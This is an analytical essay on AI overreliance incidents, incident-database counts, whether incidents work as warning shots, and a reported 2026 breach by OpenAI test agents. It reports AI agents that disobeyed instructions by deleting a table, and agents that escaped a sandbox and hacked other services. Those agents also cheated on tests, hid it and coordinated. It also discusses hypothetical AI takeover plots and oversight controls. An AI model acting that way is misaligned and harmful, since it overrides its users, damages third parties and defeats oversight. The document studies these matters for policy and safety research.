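An agent can exceed its authority in the same incident in which a user delegates too much, because users limit agents through both permissions, which determine what an agent can do, and instructions, which tell it what it may do. Suppose a user gives a coding agent full access to a live customer database and asks it to find the cause of an error without changing anything. The agent deletes a table that it takes to be unused. It has exceeded its authority, because the instruction was clear. The user has also delegated too much, because read-only access would have been enough for the task, and with full access only the agent's compliance with the instruction protected the data. Ezell and colleagues (2025) list a tendency not to follow instructions among the weaknesses of agents.

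The agent that left its user's computer unusable in 2024 fits this pattern.

The result would be less clear if the user had told the agent to "tidy up the database". Deleting an unused table is a plausible reading of that request, so the vague instruction and broad access would be mostly at fault. Even when an agent breaks an instruction, the user has not necessarily delegated too much. If the agent had done the same job well thousands of times, and could not do it with less access, trusting it again may have been reasonable even if it then failed.

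Whether both sides contributed to an event is a separate question from how much blame each deserves. The Benavides jury had to decide the shares, and it put most of the blame on the driver and held Tesla liable for a third.

An investigator needs the user's instructions, the agent's permissions at the time, and a log of its actions to work out what happened. The agent's written reasoning can help, but Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even weaker evidence, because it comes from the system under investigation. Trying to restore a backup is a more reliable way for a user to find out whether deleted data can be recovered than asking the agent.

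## How common these incidents are, and what the records can show

An investigator with an agent's logs can work out how one incident happened. Researchers who want to know how common overreliance is rarely have records that good, so they turn to public collections of news reports, such as the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative created and maintains.

### A count of 147

Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to count the overreliance cases in this database. They gave each model the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents and had it label each incident yes or no for overreliance. They counted only the incidents that all three models labeled yes, which came to 147, or 11 percent.

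The instructions defined overreliance as trusting an AI system too much without adequate verification or oversight. Examples included following recommendations uncritically, growing inattentive because the automation seemed trustworthy, and letting AI alone make a decision that needed human judgment. The models had to answer no if a system had simply made an error, or if the incident was about privacy, malicious use or a technical failure unrelated to oversight. Bias counted only if people had failed to check the biased output. Voice-cloning scams did not count, because the victim is deceived by AI and does not knowingly rely on it.

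The yearly number of overreliance incidents grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as a "sustained share" of all reported incidents over that period, so the increase does not show that overreliance grew faster than other AI harms.

Requiring all three models to agree makes the count conservative. If each model independently recognised 80 percent of real cases, all three would agree on only 51 percent of them, so the list would miss about half. If each also wrongly accepted 10 percent of other incidents, all three would wrongly accept one in 1,000, so nearly every incident on the list would be a real case.

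The researchers' own check suggests that the list contains more mistakes than that. One researcher labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' labels. In the published results, the models and the researcher each labelled 37 incidents as overreliance, but only 26 were the same. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.528, which the paper calls moderate. The models therefore seem to share some mistakes, or to read the definition differently from the researcher.

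These results conflict with the paper's description of the sample. The paper says half of the 100 incidents came from those the models had accepted, so the models' total should be 50, not 37.

If the published results are right, the researcher found overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents he or she checked among those the models had rejected. The same proportion of all 1,192 rejected incidents would be about 210. Adding 70 percent of the 147 incidents the models accepted, the share the researcher would also have accepted, gives a total of about 310, or 23 percent of the database. This estimate is very rough because it depends on one person's reading of 63 incidents, but it suggests that the real number in the database could easily be twice the published one. Ibrahim and colleagues consider their labels good enough to describe trends, but recommend more raters and a larger sample before anyone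 uses them to compare categories or test for a change at a particular time.

### How an event becomes an entry

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database's editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, if at least one published report supports it. An entry therefore does not prove that the harm happened as described.

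A case of overreliance becomes an entry only if someone suffers harm or narrowly escapes it, someone discovers that an AI system played a part, a journalist or another writer reports it, someone submits the report, and an editor accepts it. Cases drop out at every step, some kinds much more often than others.

More incidents probably go unrecorded because nobody discovers the AI's role than for any other reason. A patient whose doctor followed a wrong suggestion from software may never learn that software was involved, and the same is true of many people arrested after a face-recognition match. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning learned that he had used ChatGPT only because he recovered enough to tell them. A fake citation in a court filing is much easier to discover because the opposing lawyer has a reason to check.

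Journalists are more likely to cover a death, a famous company or a new kind of mistake than another small, familiar error. Contributors to incident records submit stories they happen to read, so they are more likely to miss one in a small local newspaper.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 fake citations and 1,000 pieces of bad health advice each cause some harm. People discover AI's role in half of the court cases and 2 percent of the health cases. The press covers 20 percent of the discovered court cases and 5 percent of the discovered health cases, and half of the covered cases reach the database. The database will contain 50 court cases and, on average, half a health case. Someone who compared the entries would think harmful fake citations were 100 times as common as harmful health advice.

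The database's editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues point out that a chatbot with millions of users can harm thousands of them even if it rarely hallucinates. The editors classify a case as a "variant" of an existing incident if it has the same causes, involves the same systems and does similar harm. This keeps the collection manageable, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of the number of people harmed. Charlotin's database of court decisions counts each decision separately and has 939 from before 2026, more than six times the 147 overreliance incidents of every kind that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

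The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is even harder to count. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. An editor could record one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family. Some harms have no separate events to record. If doctors slowly lose the ability to work without AI, the loss may show up only in statistics about many patients.

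A mistake that somebody catches in time usually leaves no record. The database does include near harms, such as an early entry on Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, but those cars were on public streets, where other people could see them. When a lawyer looks up an invented case and deletes it from a draft, nobody is harmed, nobody else sees the mistake, and the lawyer has no reason to tell a newspaper. If one law firm catches 99 of its 100 invented citations and another misses its only one, each firm would appear in the records once, although the first is very good at checking and the second may not check at all. Incident databases therefore can't show how often verification works.

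### One case, several labels

The AI Incident Database also carries labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into seven broad domains and narrower categories within them. One of the narrower categories, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers trusting or relying on AI in ways that lead to emotional or material dependence, inappropriate expectations, or harm in critical situations such as a medical emergency. A language-model tool assigned the labels, and *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presents this labeling as a proof of concept.

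In a version of the data with 988 classified incidents, the five largest domains account for 948. Human–computer interaction, the domain that contains overreliance, is not one of the five. If each incident has a single domain, at most 40 incidents, or 4 percent, can have the label "overreliance and unsafe use". At the rate Ibrahim and colleagues found, about 108 of the 988 incidents would involve overreliance, so most of these must have other labels.

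The Mata filing, for example, fits three categories. ChatGPT produced false cases, which fits "false or misleading information" (105 incidents). It also failed at a legal task in which errors matter, which fits "lack of capability or robustness", the largest category (253 incidents). And a lawyer trusted it without checking its output adequately, which fits "overreliance and unsafe use". Anyone who must choose one category will leave out the other two. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams could fit at least as many categories, since it could also count as unequal performance across groups.

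A separate label for the main cause of each incident creates the same difficulty, because overreliance normally involves both the AI system and people. The labeled cause is the AI system in 699 of the 988 incidents and people in 281.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked whether overreliance was present, regardless of other causes, while the MIT labels give only the most fitting category, so both results can be right. A yes-or-no answer for each contributing cause is more useful for prevention, because it shows how many incidents better checking might have stopped. Another set of labels in the database, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, lets annotators mark a technical cause as known or only likely, though Paeth and colleagues reported that only 188 of more than 750 incidents had these labels. The same distinction would suit overreliance, because a news story often doesn't say whether anybody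 checked the output.

The share of incidents in any category also depends on what else people report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35 percent of all incidents in one version of the data to malicious actors, but 57 percent of those from 2025. Most of the malicious incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The initiative also found that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. That share can fall even if AI systems fail just as often. If 30 out of 300 incidents involve overreliance and people then report 200 more deepfake scams, the share involving overreliance falls from 10 to 6 percent without any change in overreliance.

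The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also works from public reports, though with different methods, and the AI Incident Database plans to align its terms with the OECD's. Comparing the two could reveal editing mistakes in either. But if both showed a rise in overreliance, neither would independently confirm the other, because both miss cases that no one reported publicly.

### The missing denominator

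Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky it is to rely on AI, because we would also need to know how often people use it. Suppose that use grows tenfold, incidents grow fivefold, and the average incident does the same amount of harm as before. The rate of incidents per use would halve, but the total harm would grow fivefold.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
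| Wrong outputs | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful incidents | 100 | 500 |
| Incidents per 10,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per 1,000 wrong outputs | 2 | 5 |

Someone deciding whether to use the system would care most about the rate per use, which has improved. A hospital or court dealing with the consequences would care about the total, which is five times as high. The last row comes closest to measuring overreliance, and it has got worse. The system makes fewer mistakes per use, but a larger share of them end in harm, perhaps because people check less.

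Changes in reporting can hide all of this. If 5 percent of incidents reached a database in the earlier period and 10 percent in the later one, entries would rise from 5 to 50. Recorded incidents would then have grown as fast as use, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the risk per use had not changed.

Some organisations do record how much a system is used. Detroit's police count their face-recognition searches, and Tesla counts the miles driven on Autopilot. Researchers in the lung pathology trial counted readings, wrong predictions and the errors that pathologists adopted. There is no comparable public record of ordinary chatbot use. A developer can count conversations, but it usually can't see whether an answer was wrong or what the user did next. Mandatory incident reporting would add cases that the press misses, but it would not supply the number of uses unless the rules required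 it.

### What 272 experts expected

Because there is no measured rate, some researchers have asked experts for their judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists on 24 risks between September and November 2025, using the categories of the MIT repository. The study ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

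For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked first, with an average of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe if governments and organisations took no further measures. Participants gave every one of the 24 risks, including overreliance, more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even if governments and organisations took practical, affordable precautions.

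When all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance ranked eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field especially striking, or worry about harms that the severity scale does not capture. One participant described overreliance as a gradual loss of critical judgment that is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. The severity scale is based on deaths, money and violations of rights, so it has no obvious way to measure that loss.

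Another participant argued that even minor harm was too low a rating, because a single court brief with invented cases could easily cost $10,000, the point where minor financial harm begins on the study's scale. Reaching $1 million, where "substantial" harm begins, would take 100 such briefs, and reaching $100 billion would take ten million. Errors like these could plausibly add up to substantial harm, but a catastrophe would require something different, such as many hospitals or banks relying on the same faulty system.

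Overlapping labels also affect the ranking. "False or misleading information" came fifth for severity, with an average of 3.44 and a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe. Its definition includes harm from decisions based on false beliefs, which often happens when somebody overrelies on a chatbot. An expert could have counted invented court cases or bad medical advice under either heading. If the study had combined the two, overreliance might have ranked much higher.

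Saeri and colleagues say that these percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Seeing other people's reasons can correct misunderstandings, but it doesn't provide the missing data. If a catastrophe happens before the estimates end in September 2030, researchers will have to decide whether it counts as overreliance, false information or a system failure before they can say which estimate was right.

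## Whether these incidents work as warnings

A single incident can change what people believe about AI, what they do about it, or both, even though incident databases can't show how often overreliance does harm. More than three years of invented citations are strong evidence that lawyers should check what a chatbot gives them, yet some still don't. An incident can also alarm people about a danger it is poor evidence for.

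### What an incident is evidence of

An event is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = chance of the event if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the event if it is false.

We can update a belief by multiplying the odds we gave it beforehand by this ratio. Suppose a law firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new research tool is bad and puts an invented case in one brief out of ten. Otherwise, the tool is good and does so in one brief out of 1,000. If the first brief contains an invented case, which is 100 times as likely with a bad tool, the odds that the tool is bad go from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92 percent.

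Suppose one of the firm's lawyers also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI systems will one day pursue their own aims against people's wishes. The invented case should hardly change her estimate. Language models make up cases because of how developers train and test them, and they would do so whether or not later systems had dangerous aims. Even if she thinks the invented case is 5 percent more likely if later systems will have such aims than if they won't, her estimate should rise only to 10.4 percent. Another thousand invented cases would add almost nothing, because once she knows that models make up cases, she should expect more of them either way.

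Overreliance cases are better evidence about people. The table below applies made-up numbers to one observation, that lawyers were still filing invented citations three years after *Mata*.

| Hypothesis | Chance of the observation if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts will see many more invented citations | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Organisations will skip cheap, well-known checks on much more powerful AI systems | 80% | 40% | 2 |
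| Advanced AI systems will pursue aims of their own | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The middle row matters for catastrophic risk because many plans for controlling powerful AI depend on people reviewing its work. It is also relevant to Christiano's scenario, in which society depends too much on automation to recover from many failures at once. But a lawyer with a three-day deadline is not much like a safety team at an AI company, so the ratio should be modest.

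A period without incidents is also only weak evidence that AI is safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers when governments that had restricted the most advanced AI might relax the limits. It treats harmful incidents as a reason to keep the limits, but the absence of incidents as only weak evidence for lifting them, because AI that is safe under the limits may not be safe without them. Suppose dangerous AI would cause a visible incident in 30 percent of years and safe AI in 10 percent. A year without an incident would then lower a 50 percent estimate of danger only to 44 percent.

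The same paper warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. Staged or exaggerated incidents make warnings more common even when AI is safe, so every warning, including the real ones, becomes weaker evidence of danger.

### Whether dangerous systems would fail early

Some people expect plenty of warning because flawed systems will act before capable ones do. Suppose 1,000 AI systems are secretly planning to seize power, and each estimates how many years it needs to prepare. They actually need ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest estimate, most likely a little under four years, will strike first, so it will probably fail and give the others away. With ten systems, the first attack would most likely come after about seven and a half years. Even with three, the chance that all of them wait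 the full ten years is one in eight, so the first to strike would probably still be unready.

The calculation holds only if the systems make mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one model would probably share its errors and behave more like a single system. The argument is also weaker if AI improves very quickly, because a capable system could appear and succeed before the overconfident ones acted.

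A more modest version of the argument does not assume that AI systems plot against people. A friendly AI system can cause a disaster if people give it a job it cannot do. For example, a military drone could mistake paintball players for soldiers. People have already submitted court citations that AI invented, which shows that they will use AI for work it cannot do dependably. The public might demand strict limits on AI after a death, whether it came from malice or from a mistake. Overreliance could then cause a warning shot, even though the event would be poor evidence that AI systems want to harm anyone.

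Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone, doubt that an AI disaster would convince the public of this. They argue in If Anyone Builds It that a superintelligent system would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it, so a survivable disaster will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Developers could then offer better AI as the remedy. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, a company might say that it needed more advanced AI to defend against pandemics, or that the chatbot had been too stupid to see through the request. Developers could make a milder version of this argument about invented citations, since a more accurate model is an obvious remedy.

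Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a small disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. A response can go far beyond the evidence if powerful people have already prepared it. After September 11, 2001, for example, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the public treats AI harms as one problem or many. In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 American adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This suggests that people connect the harms to some extent, but people who are pessimistic in general would also answer this way, so the survey does not show that one kind of harm makes people worry about another.

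### Why people discount near misses

After a near miss, people can conclude either that they were lucky or that the danger was exaggerated. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that a warning shot is therefore "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Its example is the Cold War, when commanders several times ordered nuclear attacks or came close to doing so. Some people take these episodes as proof of how dangerous the period was, while others point out that no city was destroyed.

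According to the essay, many industrial accidents result from normalization of deviance, in which people get used to departing from safe practice because nothing has gone wrong so far. The same can be expected with AI. When an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened users, people laughed because it could not carry out the threats. Microsoft patched it, and similar behavior in later models was no longer news.

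Overreliance produces near misses all the time. Suppose a lawyer files 20 briefs without checking them and nobody complains. If each brief had a 2 percent chance of getting him into trouble, he would still have a 67 percent chance of a clean record. If the risk were 0.1 percent, that chance would be 98 percent. A clean record is only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk, so it should reassure him very little, but it probably feels to him like strong evidence that his habit is safe.

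Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster works as a warning only if people already hold a belief that it would confirm, can quickly recognise that it does, and know what to do next. They imagine an AI system that controls intensive care equipment and decides to let thousands of patients die. The news would arrive one hospital at a time, and the first explanations might be a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have lost interest.

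This fits the history of *Mata* well. Judges already believed that lawyers must read the cases they cite, and the fake cases confirmed that belief. The lawsuit was about a serving cart, so it gave judges no reason to start thinking about whether society was becoming too dependent on AI if they hadn't already.

An event that persuades only people who were already half convinced is more of a trigger than a warning. To persuade even them, it has to surprise them, or they will have nothing to reconsider. The most effective events are probably those that many people considered possible but expected much later, if at all. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have been one. It did no obvious harm, but it prompted open letters from researchers, changes to the European Union's AI Act and new government institutes for AI safety.

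*Warning shots*, an essay by someone who used to assume that a warning would get politicians' attention, questions whether society can still take one in. It argues that political groups now live in different realities, each shaped by its own algorithms. On AI, at least, Americans are less divided than this implies. In an October 2026 poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

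### Accidents as engineering evidence

Another view is that accidents matter less for creating political will than for giving engineers a real failure to study. Governments and airlines already want planes to be safe, and they investigate crashes to learn what failed. On this view, research on hypothetical AI failures can't reveal every problem, so society will have to find some in real use, preferably small ones, and fix them as they appear.

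If Anyone Builds It objects that AI developers cannot investigate failures in this way. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and understood how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When a language model misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. The developer therefore can't be sure that the problem won't return in another form.

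The objection is much weaker for overreliance, because the part that failed is usually a human procedure. Nobody needs to understand how ChatGPT works to see that Stephen Aarons should have searched the trial transcript for his witnesses' names, or that Detroit's detectives should not have used a lineup to confirm a face-recognition match. The settlement in the Williams case fixed the second problem on paper without changing the software. Overreliance incidents may therefore be more useful as engineering evidence than stranger and more frightening ones.

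Few incidents seem to lead to such changes, however. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) looked at responses to 1,060 AI incidents of all kinds. Laws or organisational policies changed after 79 of them (7.45 percent). The design or development of an AI system changed after 112 (10.57 percent), and a product, feature or dataset was removed after 47 (4.43 percent). These figures could be too low, because a change may come years later or without any public mention of the incident. They also count changes that may not have worked. Tesla's 2023 recall, for example, may not have made drivers more attentive.

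### Eight conditions for an effective warning

Some advocates of halting the development of more powerful AI have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to produce an effective response. They graded several possible disasters, including a pandemic that AI helped to cause and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, as pass, uncertain or fail. They concluded that a warning that leads to the right response may never come, so governments should not wait for one.

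They did not grade overreliance, so the grades in this table are new judgments, and other people could reasonably disagree with some of them. Each kind of case is graded as a possible warning about AI development in general.

| Condition | Invented citations | Harmful chatbot advice | Wrongful arrests | Autopilot crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: it will probably happen | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
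| Timely: people still have time to act | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sudden: it creates a shared moment | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Unexpected: it changes people's minds | Fail | Uncertain | Uncertain | Fail |
| Attribution: people see AI as a cause | Pass | Uncertain | Fail | Uncertain |
| Backlash: it turns people against further AI development | Fail | Uncertain | Fail | Fail |
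| Response available: a workable policy has supporters | Pass, but narrow | Uncertain | Pass, but narrow | Pass, but narrow |

All four kinds of case have already happened, so they meet the criterion in the first row. They don't meet the criterion of suddenness because they happen one at a time over many years. A chatbot's part in a death or a driver's reliance on Autopilot can be shocking, but no single case has been large enough to hold the whole public's attention for long.

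People don't always attribute these incidents to AI. Chatbots are known to have invented cases cited in court filings, but judges blame the lawyers. Many people arrested after a face-recognition match never learn that police used one. Companies have blamed users in the chatbot and Autopilot cases, and a jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the blame for the Benavides Autopilot crash. Overreliance nearly always involves a person who could have checked the AI, so it is easy to blame that person instead.

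The last two rows conflict. Most of these problems have workable remedies, such as requiring lawyers to sign a statement that they have checked every citation, or barring arrests based on a match alone. But these remedies are narrow, and they may solve the problem that caused the outrage while leaving little pressure for broader change. That is a good result for anyone who wants fewer wrongful arrests, and a failure only for someone hoping for a general warning about AI.

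Nobody has shown that an event must meet all eight conditions to work as a warning, and change can come without a single dramatic event. Detroit's new rules, for example, followed a lawsuit that Robert Williams settled more than four years after his arrest. The conditions are probably more useful for identifying what a particular event lacked than for predicting how many it must meet to work as a warning.

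### Three Mile Island and Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an older explanation of why only some crises change policy. In his account, three streams have to come together. In the problem stream, a disaster or a shocking statistic forces people to pay attention to a problem. In the policy stream, experts have a solution that looks practical and affordable. In the politics stream, the public mood, a new government or organised interests favour action. When the streams meet, a policy window opens briefly, and somebody has to be ready to push a proposal through.

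The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a useful test because it did little direct harm and human error contributed to it. On 28 March 1979 a cooling system malfunctioned. Further mechanical failures and operator mistakes made matters worse, and part of a reactor core melted. The plant released very little radiation and nobody died immediately, but about 140,000 people left their homes.

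In the problem stream, officials contradicted each other about the Three Mile Island accident and the press covered it intensely. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier, so the accident seemed to confirm a story that millions of people already knew. In the politics stream, support for nuclear power split, and President Carter appointed a commission to investigate. The commission's report led the regulator to reform operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment for the people who use it.

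The policy stream fits less neatly because, although better training was a familiar idea, the most original response took shape after the accident. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which set standards, inspected plants and let operators compare performance with one another. So a solution doesn't have to be complete before the crisis, as long as people with the money and expertise can build it while the window is open.

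Kingdon's model is also easier to apply afterwards than in advance. A historian can usually find a problem, a solution and favourable politics if policy changed, or infer that one of the three was missing if it didn't. A stricter test would cover many different accidents and have experts judge soon after each one whether all three were present, before anyone knew what governments would do.

The Pennsylvania accident did not lead to an international treaty, though other countries studied it and improved their own training. No radiation had crossed a border, and the United States could correct the main faults itself. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread fallout across Europe, and governments agreed on two international conventions within five months. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the member states. The nuclear industry then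 created a worldwide association modelled on the institute set up in the United States after the Pennsylvania accident.

Three Mile Island is an encouraging example of ordinary operators' mistakes leading to better practice. But nuclear companies had a strong reason to police each other, because an accident at one plant turned the public against all of them. A law firm has no such reason to check a competitor's citations, and may even gain clients when the competitor embarrasses itself. There were also few enough nuclear plants to inspect them all, whereas hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Training might also achieve less, since it did not reduce errors of omission in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

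### The Hugging Face breach

The AI incident with the strongest claim so far to be a warning shot was not mainly a case of overreliance. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents escaped and broke into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

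*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter. He told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the breach. He also said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it.

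Overreliance did play some part. OpenAI relied on barriers that did not hold, and Forlini reports that the company had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Staff at a leading AI company missed or discounted early signs, as users of much simpler systems do.

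The responses came quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says it is reviewing the incident with outside advisers |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks, and tightens its controls |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an outside analysis |
| 10–11 September | Senators from both parties demand information from OpenAI |
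| 29 September | A non-profit group sues OpenAI to stop its agents entering other people's computers without permission |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI agents |
| November | Members of the House of Representatives from both parties form an AI safety caucus |

The first date comes from OpenAI (2026), which promised a public report and later added that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behavior. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

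It is hard to say how much of this the breach caused. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never paused parts of its AI development over safety before. But the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy committed it to pausing development in that case. The breach probably made the pause more urgent, but OpenAI had written that commitment in advance, which supports the idea that a warning works best when a response is ready.

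OpenAI expects the new controls to add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training, so they are more than symbolic. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they must pause the training run or test.

### What the breach is evidence of

At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said of recent incidents with agents, "These are our warning shots." How far he is right depends on what the incidents are taken to warn of. The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that current agents will sometimes break rules, work together and hide what they are doing to reach a goal, but weaker evidence that they have goals nobody gave them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After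 Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says that, in OpenAI's account, the models were pursuing the goal of the test. In three incidents involving its own models, Anthropic likewise found no evidence that they had aims of their own.

An agent that attacks another company to do well in a test is dangerous even if its developer set the goal. The breach should change people's beliefs much more than an invented citation should, because agents that reliably stayed within their limits would not have caused it.

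People can still see the same event and reach different conclusions. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in November that the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe was "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He may have taken the attack on his own company into account and still held this view. Someone who began with a probability of one in a million and gave the breach a likelihood ratio of ten would now put it at about one in 100,000, which is still close to zero, while someone who began at 10 percent would now be at 53 percent. Exame notes that Delangue's figure is a personal judgment, and that measuring failures like this one does not produce a rate of future catastrophe.

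More detailed investigation could narrow the disagreement. METR wants independent researchers to establish the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would investigate whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take months. The outside analysis of the breach was narrower. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although its agents had been leaving each other messages for months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

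### Why it drew more response than overreliance

The size of the harm can't explain the difference in attention, because the breach compromised computer systems, while the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA linked to misuse killed at least 14 people. A better explanation is that the agents carried out the breach themselves, which left nobody to blame except the one company responsible for them. In the other incidents, people could also blame the careless lawyer, distracted driver or hasty detective who relied on the AI system.

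*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) similarly argues that the response to incidents depends heavily on whether identifiable companies control the technology and have something to lose. It contrasts self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. No comparable restraint followed the release of new deepfake tools, which anonymous people use all over the world.

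Its statistics do not prove this. The study compared reported risk in the six months before and after 17 events in the history of self-driving cars. Changes such as the one after a fatal Autopilot crash in May 2016 were not statistically significant. The study suggests that quick corrections offset the initial shock within those six months, but the results would look much the same if the events had made no difference. The explanation is still plausible, and overreliance falls between its two examples because the developer is easy to identify, but the decisions to rely on its product are spread among millions of users.

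The breach also confirmed a fear many people already had. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) connects the senators' inquiries to growing concern in Washington about AI escaping human control. Warnings about overreliance have no comparable story behind them, since few people have seen a film about a disaster caused by failing to check an AI's work.

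Overreliance has also prompted action. The Tesla recall covered about two million cars, Detroit rewrote its rules on face recognition, and several states have sued OpenAI over claims about the reliability of its products. These responses may affect more people's daily lives than a two-week pause in training. But the breach was a single event that drew a faster response, aimed at how companies develop AI, while responses to overreliance have mostly concerned one product or profession at a time.

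Alarm over the breach also seems to have limits. In the CBS survey, very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego replied that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet and social media so severely, was unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Such disclosures could strengthen the warning or make the next breach seem normal.

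The politics may now be more favourable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. The poll result covers worries about much more than rogue agents, so it's a poor measure of the breach's effect. The new House caucus plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on its response. In Kingdon's terms, it could help keep a solution ready for the next policy window. By the start of December, a business leaders' group was calling for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and one member of Congress was rewriting a bill to expand it, but these were still only proposals.

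## How regulators and legislators respond

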